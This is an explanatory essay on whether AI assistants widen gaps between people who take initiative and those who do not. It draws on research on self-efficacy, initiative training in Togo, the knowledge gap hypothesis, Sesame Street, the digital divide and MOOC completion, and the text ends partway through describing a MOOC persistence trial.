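# Do AI assistants widen the gap between people who take initiative and people who do not?

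## What initiative is, and how a tool can widen or narrow a gap

A general-purpose AI assistant is a conversational program, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, that can help with almost any task a user names. By default it does nothing until someone types or speaks, and then it works on what that person asked for. Newer systems can carry out long jobs and choose the intermediate steps, but somebody still has to give them the job. In their working paper *Agency in Humans and AI* (2025, last updated July 2026), Chai and Railton observe that the humans who operate AI systems still mostly specify the goals, while the systems have some freedom over sub-goals and plans. One of their examples is a driverless car, whose passenger has to say where to go.

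AI assistants suit people who know what they want to do. Someone who sets goals, asks for help readily and tries again after a poor answer may get a great deal out of one. A hesitant user with the same app may get almost nothing, because they seldom open it or cannot think what to ask. A tool open to everyone would then widen the gap between the two. An assistant could also narrow the gap, since it might help most where people know least. Researchers have argued for decades over versions of this question about television, the internet and online courses, and they now argue over it for AI.

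### Agency and initiative

Agency is the capacity and habit of setting one's own goals and acting on them. The psychologist Albert Bandura writes in *Reflections on an Agentic Theory of Human Behavior* (2007) that to be an agent is "to influence intentionally one's functioning and life circumstances". He breaks this into forming intentions that include plans, thinking ahead about goals and likely outcomes, holding oneself to personal standards, and reflecting on one's performance to correct it.

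Bandura argues that all of these rest on self-efficacy, the belief that one's own actions can produce the results one wants. A person who lacks that belief has little reason to start and will probably stop at the first obstacle. *Self-Efficacy Mechanism in Human Agency* (Bandura, 1982) reports that when researchers raised people's self-efficacy in causal tests, their performance rose too. By 2007 Bandura was applying the idea to the internet, writing that "it is the self-efficacious who gain Internet presence." He argued that access to communication technology does not bring participation unless people believe they can achieve something with it.

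Bandura also describes proxy agency, in which people get others who have the needed resources or knowledge to act for them. An AI assistant looks a lot like a proxy that is very easy to use. But using a proxy still takes some agency, because a person has to want something in particular and ask for it.

Initiative is the part of agency that an observer can see. The standard definition comes from work psychology, where *Personal Initiative* (Frese and Fay, 2001) describes it as behaviour that is self-starting, proactive and persistent. Self-starting people pursue goals they set themselves, without being told to. Proactive people look ahead instead of waiting for a demand, and persistent people carry on through setbacks and other people's resistance. The paper gives the example of a university secretary whose job is to book travel through one approved agency. She finds its service poor, calls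 other agencies, checks prices online and negotiates a better deal. Nobody told her to do this, and doing only the booking task her employer defined would never have revealed that she could.

Frese and Fay treat initiative as behaviour, and the case they start from shows how much it depends on circumstances. After German unification, western managers complained that workers in the east lacked initiative. Frese and colleagues found that initiative was indeed lower there, partly because eastern jobs were simpler and gave workers less control. Initiative also changes jobs, since employees who show a lot of it go on to make their own work more complex and self-directed. So "high-agency" and "low-agency" are best read as the ends of a scale on which the same person can move depending on the situation, as a manager who is confident at work may be hesitant as a patient.

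Asking for help is the form of initiative most relevant to AI assistants. The sociologist Jessica McCrory Calarco studied how it develops in children for her doctoral research at the University of Pennsylvania. She followed 56 white working-class and middle-class pupils at one public elementary school from third to fifth grade, observing lessons and interviewing teachers, parents and children, according to Education Week (2011). Penn Today, the university's news site, reported that middle-class pupils called out, walked up to the teacher and even interrupted. Working-class pupils rarely asked for help, and did so as a last resort. When they did want help, they tended to hang back or sit with a hand up, so they waited longer for the teacher to notice.

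These children shared a school and had teachers who wanted them to ask for help, so formally they had much the same access to it. But the teachers seldom said they wanted questions, and they responded more to children who asked directly, whom they also came to see as more proactive learners. Calarco traced part of the difference in how children asked to the home, where middle-class parents coached their children on when to ask and what words to use. A study of 56 pupils at one school cannot show how common the pattern is or how much it affects what children eventually learn. It does show in detail how people can miss out on help that is free and in the room. Pupils have since behaved similarly with Khanmigo, a school AI tutor that they rarely asked for help.

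### Initiative and its stand-ins

Calarco's study also shows why initiative is hard to measure. She first compared people by social class, which was associated with asking for help but is also associated with income, parents' schooling and much else. A diagram in Frese's *Mitarbeiter*, a set of German lecture slides, separates initiative from other characteristics of people and their jobs. It puts job qualifications and cognitive ability in one box, personality in another, the control and complexity of the job in a third, and self-efficacy in a separate box for a person's orientations.

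Most research on who benefits from a technology records education, income, age, occupation or access, which are easy to ask about, but does not measure initiative. Suppose a survey finds that graduates use AI assistants more than people who left school early. Graduates may have more practice at starting things and asking, their jobs may involve more writing, or their employers may pay for the subscription. The remedy depends on the explanation. A cheaper product helps people who lack access, lessons help people who lack skill, and an assistant that starts the conversation helps people who hesitate. A gap by education is therefore only indirect, and sometimes very weak, evidence of a gap by initiative.

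### Teaching initiative in Togo

If training people in initiative achieves something that ordinary training does not, then initiative is probably more than skill or schooling. Campos, Frese and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Teaching personal initiative beats traditional training in boosting small business in West Africa*, a study of 1,500 owners of very small businesses in Lomé, the capital of Togo. The owners had about nine years of schooling on average, and the median business earned about $84 a month in profit. The researchers sorted the owners by gender and sector and grouped them in threes with similar profits. In each group, they randomly assigned one owner to no training, one to traditional business training and one to personal-initiative training.

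Both courses ran for 36 classroom hours over four weeks, and a trainer then visited each business for three hours a month for four months. The traditional course, an established International Finance Corporation programme called Business Edge, covered accounting, marketing, managing staff and registering a firm. The initiative course taught people to start things unprompted, spot opportunities, set goals, plan, seek feedback and get past obstacles. In one exercise, described in the paper's supplement, owners wrote out their last working day, marked where they had only reacted, such as by waiting for customers, and wrote down what they could have started instead. Business Edge also taught owners what loans banks offer and how to apply for one, while the initiative trainers deliberately gave out no list of lenders and had owners work out for themselves where to find credit.

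In four surveys over about two and a half years, owners in the initiative group earned 30% more profit than the untrained group, or about $60 more per month. The traditional group earned 11% more than the untrained group, which was not statistically significant. The difference between the two courses was statistically significant for profits but not for sales. Initiative training cost $756 per person invited and paid for itself in about a year.

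These are intent-to-treat effects, which average over everyone offered a tool or a course, including people who never took it up. About 84% of those invited to the initiative course attended. If the invitation had no effect on the rest, the gain for those who attended was about $71 a month ($60 divided by 0.844).

Campos and colleagues also report some results in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely scores spread around their average. Dividing an effect by the standard deviation lets researchers compare effects across different tests and scales. An effect of 0.1 SD would move someone from the middle of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 54th percentile, and education researchers consider an effect of that size small to moderate. Initiative training raised scores on an index of innovation, which includes things like new products and new business ideas, by 0.31 SD, while traditional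 training raised them by 0.12 SD.

The best evidence that initiative is distinct from skill comes from comparing the two courses in the trial. Both raised the number of good business practices that owners used by almost the same amount, and the traditional course improved bookkeeping more. Yet profits and initiative both rose much more in the initiative group. The researchers measured initiative with a questionnaire (one of its seven items is "I actively attack problems") and with outside coders who rated the changes owners had made. The initiative course's effect on initiative was still present in the last survey, two years and five months after the course. The traditional course's smaller effect on initiative had disappeared by the last two surveys.

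Owners reported their own profits, which is a reason for caution. However, the researchers presented the survey as separate from the training, and gratitude or bravado should have inflated the answers of both trained groups. The gains would disappear if the missing owners in the untrained group had all been its most successful, but that is an extreme assumption, and the result holds under milder ones. One could also object that setting goals and spotting opportunities are skills, in which case the trial compares two kinds of skill.

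For hesitant users, the trial's most important limit is who took part. All the participants already ran a business, had applied in response to a publicity campaign, and had to pay about $10 to attend. Before any training, they rated their own initiative at 4.2 out of 5 on average. The trial is good evidence that initiative can rise among people who already have a fair amount of it, but we can only guess whether the same 36 hours would help someone who would never have applied.

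### Amplifier or equaliser

Two predictions compete over what a powerful new tool does to people who start from different places.

Kentaro Toyama, a computer scientist who co-founded Microsoft Research India to apply technology to social problems, drew a pessimistic conclusion from that sort of work. He later wrote that technology "amplifies people's capacities in the direction of their intentions" (quoted by Newport in *Technology Alone Won't Make You Better at What You Do*). On this view, technology multiplies what people bring to it, so it achieves little where capacity or intention is close to zero. In *Technology as Amplifier in International Development*, Toyama (2011) describes a thought experiment in which a university researcher and a very poor farmer from a remote village get the same internet-connected computer and 24 hours to raise as much money as possible for charity. The researcher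 will easily raise more, and since the computers are identical, the reason must lie in education, contacts, confidence and the ability to organise.

Toyama names three mechanisms by which gaps widen. Richer people get better access. People with more education and better connections are better able to use a tool for their own purposes. And people differ in motivation, that is, in what they want to do with the tool, if anything. He does not blame people for low motivation. Someone who grows up on a half-acre farm where the harvest depends on pests, weather and the seed merchant may reasonably conclude that effort makes little difference. This is low self-efficacy again, learned from experience, and Toyama expects it to hold people back even when the technology is free.

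The economist David Autor (2024) argues in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* that AI can narrow the gaps that earlier computers widened. Computers made information easier to get, but information is only an input to decisions, and the people who made the important decisions were mostly highly educated professionals. Computers made those professionals more productive and automated much of the clerical and production work that people without degrees used to do. Conventional programs follow explicit rules, whereas AI learns from examples and picks up some of the tacit knowledge that experts cannot put into words, so Autor thinks it can support judgement itself. That support could let people without elite credentials take on some of the work now reserved for doctors, lawyers or software engineers. He made the same case for AI as a decision-support tool in an interview for MIT Shaping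 the Future of Work Initiative's *Professor David Autor on how AI could help rebuild the middle class* (2025).

Autor describes this as attainable and says it is not a forecast. Workers also need foundational training to benefit, a condition that optimistic summaries tend to leave out. A tool is useless or dangerous in untrained hands. For example, a nail gun saves a roofer hours but may injure a hobbyist.

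The two predictions conflict on capacity. Toyama says that technology cannot substitute for missing capacity, which was a fair generalisation in 2011, when the technology was computers, phones and television. But an assistant that drafts the fundraising letter, suggests whom to send it to and fixes the grammar does substitute for some of what the farmer lacked. The predictions hardly overlap on motivation, because Autor writes mainly about workers, whose jobs already supply them with tasks. He does not explain why a person with no particular task in mind would open the assistant.

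### Three numbers multiplied

A little arithmetic shows how both could be right. Take two groups who all have access to the same assistant. The average gain per person in each group is

share who start × uses per starter × gain per use.

The share of people who start using a tool is also called uptake. Toyama's point about motivation applies mostly to uptake and use. Autor's point is about the gain per use, which he expects to be large for people who lack expertise.

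This example uses invented numbers and counts the gain in hours saved. In a high-initiative group, 80% of people start using the assistant, and each of them uses it ten times, saving one hour per use. In a low-initiative group, 30% start, and each of them uses it four times, saving two hours per use. The table gives each group's average gain, along with what the low-initiative group would gain if it matched the other group's starting rate, number of uses per starter, or both.

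| Group | Share who start | Uses per starter | Hours per use | Average gain (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-initiative | 0.8 | 10 | 1 | 8 |
| Low-initiative | 0.3 | 4 | 2 | 2.4 |
| Low-initiative, equal uptake | 0.8 | 4 | 2 | 6.4 |
| Low-initiative, equal use | 0.3 | 10 | 2 | 6 |
| Low-initiative, equal uptake and use | 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 16 |

The gap widens by 5.6 hours even though each use is worth twice as much to the low-initiative group. With equal uptake and equal use, that group would gain 16 hours and the gap would narrow by 8. Catching up on only one of the two would not stop the gap from widening. If everyone were persuaded to try the assistant but how often people used it did not change, the low-initiative group would still gain 1.6 hours less than the high-initiative group. If neither uptake nor use changed, each use would have to be worth nearly seven hours to the low-initiative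 group for the two groups to gain equally.

The averages in the table are intent-to-treat effects, since they count everyone with access. Most of the difference between the two groups comes from the 70% who never started using the assistant. An evaluator who looked only at people who used it would find gains of 10 hours and 8 hours and might conclude that the groups benefit about equally.

Surveys of uptake often use another measure, the odds ratio. A group's odds of using a tool are the share who use it divided by the share who do not, and the odds ratio is one group's odds divided by the other's. In the example, the odds are 4 (0.8 / 0.2) for the high-initiative group and about 0.43 (0.3 / 0.7) for the other group. The odds ratio is therefore about 9.3, although the high-initiative group's uptake is only about 2.7 times as high.

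The chain is simplified. Early uses of a tool probably bring more benefit than later ones, which would shrink the advantage of heavy users, and people who never start might gain less per use than those who do. "Gap" also has to mean one thing throughout. If the high-initiative group began at 100 and the low-initiative group at 20, the difference would grow from 80 to 85.6 while the ratio fell slightly, from 5 to about 4.8. The difference widens whenever the group already ahead gains more.

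When researchers give everyone the same defined task and an assistant to do it with, nobody has to choose a goal or decide to begin. Uptake and use are therefore roughly equal by design, and the trial measures little besides gain per use, where Autor's case is strongest. Outside the experiment, people have to decide for themselves whether to use an assistant and how much.

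## Television and the internet: who gained from free information

Newspapers, television and the web each gave almost everyone access to a great deal of information and let them decide how much of it to take in. For more than half a century, researchers have been measuring who gains when people are left to make that choice.

### The knowledge gap hypothesis

Tichenor, Donohue and Olien (1970), three researchers at the University of Minnesota, proposed the "knowledge gap" hypothesis in *Mass Media Flow and Differential Growth in Knowledge*. They argued that as the mass media carry more information about a subject, people of higher socioeconomic status learn it faster than people of lower status, so the gap between them tends to grow, even though both groups may learn something. They used education as their measure of status. They limited the claim to science and public affairs and excluded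 subjects with specialised audiences, such as sport and stock prices.

They gave five reasons to expect a widening gap. People with more schooling read better. They already know more about most subjects, so they notice a news story and understand it. They know more people who discuss the news, and they choose to follow it more often. The last reason concerned the press. Most science and political news appeared in print, which higher-status people read more, and newspapers dropped a subject once it stopped being new, instead of repeating it until people remembered it, as advertisers do.

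Choosing to follow the news is the reason closest to initiative. Tichenor and colleagues cite another researcher who compared people to objects under Newton's laws, with uninformed people staying uninformed unless an outside force acts on them and informed people staying in motion. They also cite a campaign to teach adults in Cincinnati about the United Nations, which mostly reached the younger and better-educated people who needed it least.

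Their most striking evidence came from opinion polls that asked whether people would reach the moon in the foreseeable future. In 1949 fewer than 20% of college-educated Americans expected this, and by 1965 more than 80% did. Among people with only a grade-school education, the figure had risen to only 38%. But the pollsters did not record what anyone had read or watched, and the make-up of the college-educated group changed between the polls.

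If newspapers widen the gap, taking them away should narrow it, and a newspaper strike in 1959 allowed a test of this. After a week without a local paper, college-educated residents answered 0.44 more questions correctly on average than high-school-educated residents on an 11-question test of current events. In a nearby town that still had its paper, the difference was 1.08 questions. This fits the hypothesis, but nobody had tested either town before the strike, and the town with the paper was richer.

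Tichenor and colleagues also ran an experiment. In 1968 interviewers in Minneapolis and St. Paul asked 600 adults to read two science articles each and say what they remembered. In all four comparisons, education correlated more strongly with understanding when the topic had often been on the front page. The biggest difference was between correlations of 0.28 and 0.12. But with only about 100 readers per group, the standard test for comparing two correlations finds no significant difference in any of the four.

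The hypothesis therefore began with several pieces of suggestive evidence but nothing decisive. Its proponents thought television might be an exception, a "knowledge leveler" in some areas, because watching it depended less on education than reading newspapers did.

### Sesame Street

*Sesame Street* first aired in November 1969. Its producer, the Children's Television Workshop, wanted to prepare preschool children, especially poor children, for school. The programme was free to any household whose television could pick it up.

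The Workshop hired the Educational Testing Service, the organisation behind the SAT college admission test, to evaluate the results. Buckingham reports in *Measuring and debating effectiveness* that the first study covered 943 children, 731 of them disadvantaged. Those who watched most learned most, and disadvantaged children who were frequent viewers learned more than advantaged children who watched less. The Workshop presented this as evidence that television could narrow the gap. The evidence is weak because it compares frequent viewers in one group with less frequent viewers in the other. Whether the gap narrows depends on how much each group as a whole watches and learns.

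Thomas Cook and his colleagues re-analysed the ETS data in *Sesame Street Revisited* (1975). ETS staff had encouraged some families to watch. Without that encouragement, children gained only in recognising letters and numbers and in "relation skills", and even those gains were very small or not statistically significant. Audience ratings also suggested that advantaged children watched more. Cook concluded that the programme was "probably increasing achievement gaps in those domains where it effectively teaches" (quoted in Buckingham). He argued more broadly that a programme open to everyone will seldom close a gap, because better-off families tend to make more use of it.

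The ratings were the weakest part of this case. Surveys that the Workshop commissioned in poor neighbourhoods in the 1970s found that over 90% of the available audience had seen the programme and that between two-thirds and three-quarters watched regularly, except where it aired only on a channel that was hard to receive. ETS and the Workshop instead replied that closing the gap had never been a goal, but Buckingham shows from the Workshop's own documents that it had been. In 1998 Joan Cooney, who had led the project, said the programme had helped poor and middle-class children alike but could not close the gap "because everyone was running faster".

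In *Early Childhood Education by MOOC*, the economists Kearney and Levine (2016) used differences in television reception to study the effect of *Sesame Street* without relying on which families chose to watch. (The title compares the programme to a massive open online course, or MOOC.) In 1969 only about two-thirds of Americans lived where they could receive it. Many stations aired it on the UHF band, whose signals travelled less far and which nearly half of households with a television could not pick up. Kearney and Levine estimated each county's reception from technical factors such as distance to the transmitter. They then compared children who were below school age in 1969 with slightly older children who had already started school. If only the younger children did better in counties with good reception, *Sesame Street* was the likely reason.

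In 1980 census data, strong rather than weak television reception in a county raised the share of children in the right grade for their age by 3.2 percentage points. About 20% of the sample were behind, so this cut the share who were behind by around 16%. The effect was larger in poorer counties, at about 5.8 points where high-school dropouts headed two-thirds of households.

Kearney and Levine could sort counties, but not individual children, by disadvantage, and they did not know which children had watched. The abstract of the later journal version, *Early Childhood Education by Television*, describes the gains as "particularly for boys" and does not mention poorer areas. It also calls the estimates for later education and earnings generally imprecise. There is good evidence that the programme helped children keep up at school, but weaker evidence that it helped poor children most.

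### How both findings can be true

Cook asked what happens when families decide how much to watch. Kearney and Levine measured the effect of being able to receive the programme, whether or not children watched it (the intent-to-treat effect). That effect can be larger in poor areas even if fewer children there watch, provided each viewer gains enough.

Both conditions are plausible. Poor children had few alternatives, since only 9% of American three-year-olds and 19% of four-year-olds attended preschool in 1970. Many of them also watched the show. In the American Economic Association's *Learning from Sesame Street* (2019), Kearney said that nearly 90% of children in some disadvantaged neighbourhoods did.

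The two teams also measured different outcomes. Suppose children who score below 50 on a readiness test repeat first grade, and the programme raises a poor child's score from 45 to 52 and a richer child's from 70 to 80. The gap in scores grows from 25 to 28 points, the kind of widening that worried Cook, but the gap in grade repetition disappears because the poor child no longer repeats the year.

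*Sesame Street* also demanded very little initiative, because once somebody switched the television on, the producers chose what came next. Kearney and Levine pointed out in The New Republic that the average American preschooler watches four hours of television a day, so educational programmes can take up time that children already spend watching. But a prompt seems to have helped, because Cook found little learning among children whom nobody had encouraged to watch. In the best early trial, ETS gave randomly chosen low-income families in Winston-Salem and Los Angeles the equipment to receive the programme, and scores on a vocabulary test rose by 0.36 SD relative to the control group. ETS had also urged these families to watch, so the trial does not separate the effect of access from the effect of encouragement.

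### The internet and the three levels of digital divide

A web user has to do more than a television viewer, because the user decides where to go. Early researchers mostly counted who was online and called the gap between users and non-users the digital divide. As more people got connected, researchers began to distinguish three levels. The first is access to a device and a connection. The second is skills and use, meaning how well people can find things online and what they do there. The third is outcomes, meaning what people gain from being online, such as a better job or better health.

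For *Second-Level Digital Divide* (2002), Eszter Hargittai, then a doctoral student at Princeton, recruited a random sample of 54 internet users from one New Jersey county and asked them to find five things on the web: local cultural events, music they could listen to online, a site comparing presidential candidates' views on abortion, tax forms, and art by children. She sat behind them without helping, set no time limit, and encouraged people who wanted to give up to try several more times.

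Half of the participants completed all five tasks. Almost everyone found music and tax forms, but only 61% found a comparison of candidates. Among those who completed everything, the fastest took 2.5 minutes and the slowest about 30. Younger people did better. Education showed no clear pattern, partly because the people without degrees were younger. The county was also unusually rich and well educated, and 40% of the sample held graduate degrees.

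People who browsed for less than an hour a week completed 3.2 tasks on average, compared with about 4.5 among those who browsed for seven hours or more. Only five people were in the first group, so their average is rough. Hargittai suspected that people who find searching difficult do less of it and so never improve. Bandura's account of self-efficacy suggests the same.

Hargittai chose the goals and did much to keep participants going, so she measured skill largely apart from initiative. Learning what people do online when nobody is watching requires surveys. Hargittai and Hinnant (2008) found that better-educated users did more of what they called "capital-enhancing" activities, such as looking for jobs, reading about politics and government, and consulting financial or health information. These are the uses most likely to improve a person's prospects.

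By 2011 Dutch researchers had found that less educated people spent longer online. In *The digital divide shifts to differences in usage*, van Deursen and van Dijk (2014) surveyed 1,481 people in the Netherlands. After allowing for age, income, employment and other characteristics, highly educated people spent about 49 fewer minutes of their free time online each day than people with little education, against an overall average of 3.1 hours. Less educated people played more games and had more social contact online, but looked for information less. They also did less of what the researchers labelled personal development, which covers taking online courses, looking for vacancies and learning independently.

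Van Deursen and van Dijk call this a usage gap, to distinguish it from a knowledge gap. Most of the differences were modest. On a five-point scale from "never" to "daily", the most and least educated groups differed by about a quarter of a point on information and personal development, and by half a point on gaming. The survey covered only internet use in free time, which leaves out everything professionals do online at work. The researchers assumed that some activities are more beneficial than others but did not measure the benefits, so their survey is evidence about the second level of the divide and only suggestive about the third.

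Lack of skill does not seem to be the whole explanation. Van Deursen and van Dijk cite Helsper and Galacz (2009), who found that less educated people were the least likely to use the internet for education or economic purposes even when their access and skills were similar to other people's. They may have had other goals, or jobs that gave them less reason to use it in these ways. Internet access did not remove the differences in skill either. The University of Twente reported that 97% of Dutch people had internet access and that the gap in digital skills between more and less educated people had grown in recent years (Bruysters, 2014, *Social inequality on the Internet also on the increase*).

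### What carries over to AI assistants

An assistant removes much of the difficulty that Hargittai observed. Someone who wants to compare candidates' views on abortion can ask for the comparison in one sentence, even with misspellings, and ask for a simpler version if the first is hard to follow. That weakens two of the five reasons Tichenor and colleagues gave for a widening gap, because reading ability matters less and the material no longer has to be written for educated readers.

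Choice matters more with AI assistants than it did with newspapers. A reader who picked up a newspaper for the football results might still notice a front-page story about smoking and cancer. An assistant has no equivalent of the front page by default, and somebody who does not know that a tax credit exists is unlikely to ask how to claim it.

Prior knowledge also helps people judge the answers they get. A page of search results at least shows that sources differ, while an assistant usually gives one fluent reply. People who know something about the subject are more likely to notice a mistake in that reply, so better-educated users may get more out of it. This is a reasonable extension of the knowledge gap hypothesis to AI, but it is not yet a finding.

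Survey evidence so far mostly covers who knows of AI and who uses it. Sai Wang of Hong Kong Baptist University and her colleagues analysed the answers of 10,087 American adults in a Pew Research Center survey. They report in *Rich more likely to use AI study finds* that people with more education or income were more likely to recognise where AI is in use, feel familiar with it and use it themselves. Education was more closely related to use than income was. Feeling familiar with AI predicted awareness of it better than using it did.

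Wang attributes that last result to "hidden" AI, such as the recommendations on Netflix and Spotify, which people use without realising it. The three levels of digital divide assume that people know they are using a technology. Everyone may have equal access to hidden AI and use it equally, yet only some can respond to it. Wang's example is a job applicant who knows that employers screen applications with AI and adjusts their CV accordingly.

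This finding applies only partly to assistants, because using one always takes some initiative, while using hidden AI takes none. The education gap still appears with assistants, though. *Australia is facing an 'AI divide', new national survey shows* (Hegarty, McCosker and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a 2024 Australian survey, 62% of people with a bachelor's degree had recently used generative AI, compared with 21% of those who had not completed high school. Like the Dutch and American surveys, this one did not measure initiative.

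## Free online courses: who enrolled and who finished

Massive open online courses, or MOOCs, are university courses that anyone with an internet connection can take, usually for free. Harvard and MIT founded the MOOC platform edX in 2012, and companies such as Coursera offered similar courses. A MOOC has more structure than a web search because the teachers have chosen and ordered the topics. But learners still have to find the course, sign up and keep coming back, and usually nobody notices if they stop.

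The platforms record who signs up and who finishes, so researchers can check whether social background matters more for starting a course or for completing it. The television studies could not do this nearly as well.

### Who signed up

Hansen and Reich (2015), in *Democratizing Education?*, studied 68 courses that Harvard and MIT offered on edX between 2012 and 2014. About a million people worldwide opened at least one of them. The analysis covers 164,198 participants in the United States, aged 13 to 69, who gave a postal address that the researchers could match to a neighbourhood of roughly 1,500 people. They measured social background by the neighbourhood's median household income and its residents' average years of education, both from census data. They also used the education of the participant's parents, which came from an optional survey and was available for only about a third of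 participants.

The average participant lived in a neighbourhood with a median income of $69,641, about $12,000 above the national average. Among 13- to 17-year-olds the difference was about $23,000. An extra $20,000 in neighbourhood income raised the odds of taking part by 27%, and each extra year of average neighbourhood education raised them by 69%. Because only about one American in a thousand took part, the share of people taking part rose by nearly the same percentages.

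Neighbourhood is only a rough measure of a person's circumstances, but parents' education showed the same pattern. Among teenagers, each extra year of parental education was associated with about 45% higher odds of taking part. Participants were also better off than other people of the same age in their own county, so regional differences, such as in internet service, cannot explain the whole gap. They tended to live in more densely populated neighbourhoods than other Americans, so the courses did not mainly reach people in remote places.

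Another worry is that 43% of American participants in this age range gave no usable address. Hansen and Reich used these people's internet connections to estimate where they lived, and found that their neighbourhoods were, if anything, slightly richer. Among teenagers they were slightly poorer.

### Who finished

Hansen and Reich then looked at who earned a certificate, which requires a passing grade. The table gives the odds ratio for a one-standard-deviation rise in each measure of background. A value of 1 would mean background makes no difference.

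| Measure of background | Age | Odds of taking part | Odds of a certificate, among participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbourhood income | 13–69 | 1.44 | 1.06 |
| Neighbourhood education | 13–69 | 1.95 | 1.07 |
| Neighbourhood income | 13–17 | 1.59 | 1.13 |
| Neighbourhood education | 13–17 | 2.09 | 1.32 |
| Parents' education | 13–17 | 2.97 | 1.28 |

Across all ages, the gap was large at enrolment and modest at completion. An extra standard deviation of neighbourhood education (about 1.3 years) nearly doubled the odds of taking part (1.95 times), but raised a participant's odds of earning a certificate by only 7%, which would lift the completion rate from about 6.6% to about 7.0%. When two neighbourhoods were one standard deviation apart, residents of the better-educated one earned roughly 109% more certificates per person (1.95 × 1.07 ≈ 2.09). The difference in completion alone would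 have given them about 7% more.

Hansen and Reich describe the participants as people who "took the initiative to enroll and participate". Their result fits the view that starting is the main obstacle and that people who get past it do about equally well.

However, people from poorer neighbourhoods who signed up for a Harvard course were probably unusually motivated. We therefore cannot infer from the small gap among participants how their neighbours would have done if somebody had enrolled them. Hansen and Reich also had no survey of people who did not sign up, so they could not distinguish a lack of initiative from other reasons, such as never having heard of the courses.

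Background mattered more for teenagers than for adults. A teenager with a parent who held a bachelor's degree had about 1.75 times the odds of earning a certificate of an otherwise similar teenager in the same course whose parents had less education. This estimate is less certain than those for adults, because Hansen and Reich knew the parents' education for only 2,112 teenage enrolments. Teenagers may depend more on an adult who can help when they get stuck, but there is no way to confirm that from the data.

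### "Closing gaps" or a "rising tide"

Hansen and Reich describe two ways in which a new educational technology could benefit both richer and poorer students. In the "closing gaps" scenario, poorer students benefit more and the gap between the groups narrows. In the "rising tide" scenario, richer students benefit more and the gap widens. Hansen and Reich judge their findings to be more consistent with a rising tide.

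The study cannot show that MOOCs widened any gap, because it records who enrolled and who earned certificates but not what these people would have learned without the courses. Some might have read a textbook or taken a class at a local college instead. Certificates are also a poor measure of learning, as Ho, Reich and colleagues (2014) point out in *HarvardX and MITx*, the first-year report on these courses. An expert can earn a certificate without learning anything, and somebody who skips the tests can learn a lot.

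Hansen and Reich's figures do not measure how much each participant gained. The gain could be larger for people from less educated neighbourhoods, since a teenager whose school has no physics teacher may get far more from an MIT physics course than one at a well-equipped school. Hansen and Reich cite the later research on *Sesame Street* as a case where a gap narrowed, but their own figures contain no evidence that the gain is large enough to make up for the difference in enrolment.

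### Completion by the learner's own education

*HarvardX and MITx* (Ho, Chuang and colleagues, 2015) covers the same 68 courses but includes learners in all countries and uses their own education, which about 95% of them gave when they signed up for edX. Among participants, 69% already had a bachelor's degree. About 8.1% of these graduates earned a certificate, compared with 6.5% of participants without a bachelor's degree. After adjusting for age, gender and whether people lived in the United States, the gap shrank to 0.8 percentage points. Age made more difference, with participants over 30 about 2.5 points more likely to finish than younger ones.

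By this measure too, prior education was related much more strongly to who was in the course than to who finished it. The comparison is rough, because "without a bachelor's degree" covers both current university students and adults who left school at 16. Those adults may have been much less likely to finish. Still, 234,463 registrants in the first year, or 33%, reported a high-school education or less.

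*The MOOC Pivot* (Reich and Ruipérez-Valiente, 2019) examined 12.67 million registrations for Harvard and MIT courses up to May 2018. It sorted learners by their home country's score on the UN's Human Development Index, which combines health, education and living standards. Nearly all the growth in enrolment came from the most developed countries. In 2013–14 those countries accounted for 66% of enrolments, while the least developed group accounted for under 2%.

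Completion rates differed much less. That year, about 3.2% of enrolments from the most developed group led to a certificate, compared with 2.8% from the least developed group and 2.1% from the second least developed. Completion rates among all learners did not improve in six years.

Some courses spread more widely. Erasmus University Rotterdam (2026) compared the 200,012 learners in one of its free courses with the 203 academic programmes that had adopted its teachers' textbook. Africa had 7% of the learners and 1% of the programmes, while Europe had 27% of the learners and 42% of the programmes. This compares individuals with whole programmes, so the shares are not directly equivalent. A learner's continent also doesn't show their income or schooling, and a free course can reach many more countries while still mostly reaching graduates within them.

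### Low completion and failure

In the first year, people made 841,687 registrations and earned 43,196 certificates, a completion rate of about 5%. Reporters often cited rates like this as proof that MOOCs had failed, but 292,852 of the registrations led to no activity in the course. Signing up was free and took a few clicks, so many people did it much as they might bookmark a web page.

Ho, Reich and colleagues give an example of how misleading the certification rate can be. In July 2013 the president of edX appeared on *The Colbert Report*, a satirical television show, and daily registrations for Harvard's courses rose from 406 to 1,356. The number of new registrants who went on to earn a certificate doubled, from about 12 to 24 a day, but the certification rate fell from 3.2% to 2.5%.

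Harvard and MIT later surveyed participants about their plans, and about a third answered. Ho and colleagues found that 57% of those respondents intended to earn a certificate. The others wanted to do part of the course or just browse, or had not decided. Many had uses for the material that needed no certificate. Of those who answered a separate question, 39% said they were or had been teachers, and some of them taught the subject of the course.

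Among survey respondents, 24% of those who intended to earn a certificate did so, compared with 8% of the others. Much of the apparent failure therefore comes from counting people who did not intend to earn one. Still, about three-quarters of those who did intend to fell short, even though people who answer surveys are probably keener than those who do not. On this evidence, many people who had the initiative to start did not persist.

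The figures from four years of courses are similar, but they depend on how they are averaged. Campus Technology's *Harvard/MIT Report Analyzes 4 Years of MOOC Data* (2017) reports that in the median course, 30% of people who intended to earn a certificate did so. Class Central's *7 Insights from HarvardX and MITx's Year 4 Report* puts the share at 16% across all 537,726 such people, because one very large course with few finishers lowers the overall rate.

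In 12 courses that offered identity-verified certificates for $25 to $250, 59% of people who paid for a certificate earned it, compared with 5% of everyone else. Paying may have made people more persistent, or persistent people may have been more willing to pay, and the data are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

### Exercises to help people persist

If some people stop because they doubt that they belong, a short exercise at the start might keep them going. Kizilcec, Saltarelli and colleagues (2017) tested this idea in *Closing global achievement gaps in MOOCs*. They began with records of about 1.8 million people who had enrolled in Stanford's courses, which showed that learners from less developed countries were less likely to finish.

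Poor internet connections and weak English may explain some of this. But René Kizilcec told Stanford News that learners in less developed countries "tend to be well educated and highly motivated" (*Brief interventions help online learners persist with coursework, Stanford research finds*, 2017), so his team looked for a psychological cause. They suspected social identity threat, the fear that others will see you as less able because of the group you belong to. Earlier research had found that this fear can use up working memory and harm performance.

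The researchers ran trials in a Stanford computer science course with 2,286 learners and a Harvard public policy course with 1,165. Before each course began, they randomly gave each learner one of three short tasks. One group read and summarised accounts by past students who had worried about fitting in and later felt more comfortable. Another group wrote about how taking the course reflected their most important values. MIT News' *Small interventions, big effects* reports that the control group read and wrote about study skills, a task that earlier work had found to have no effect on performance.

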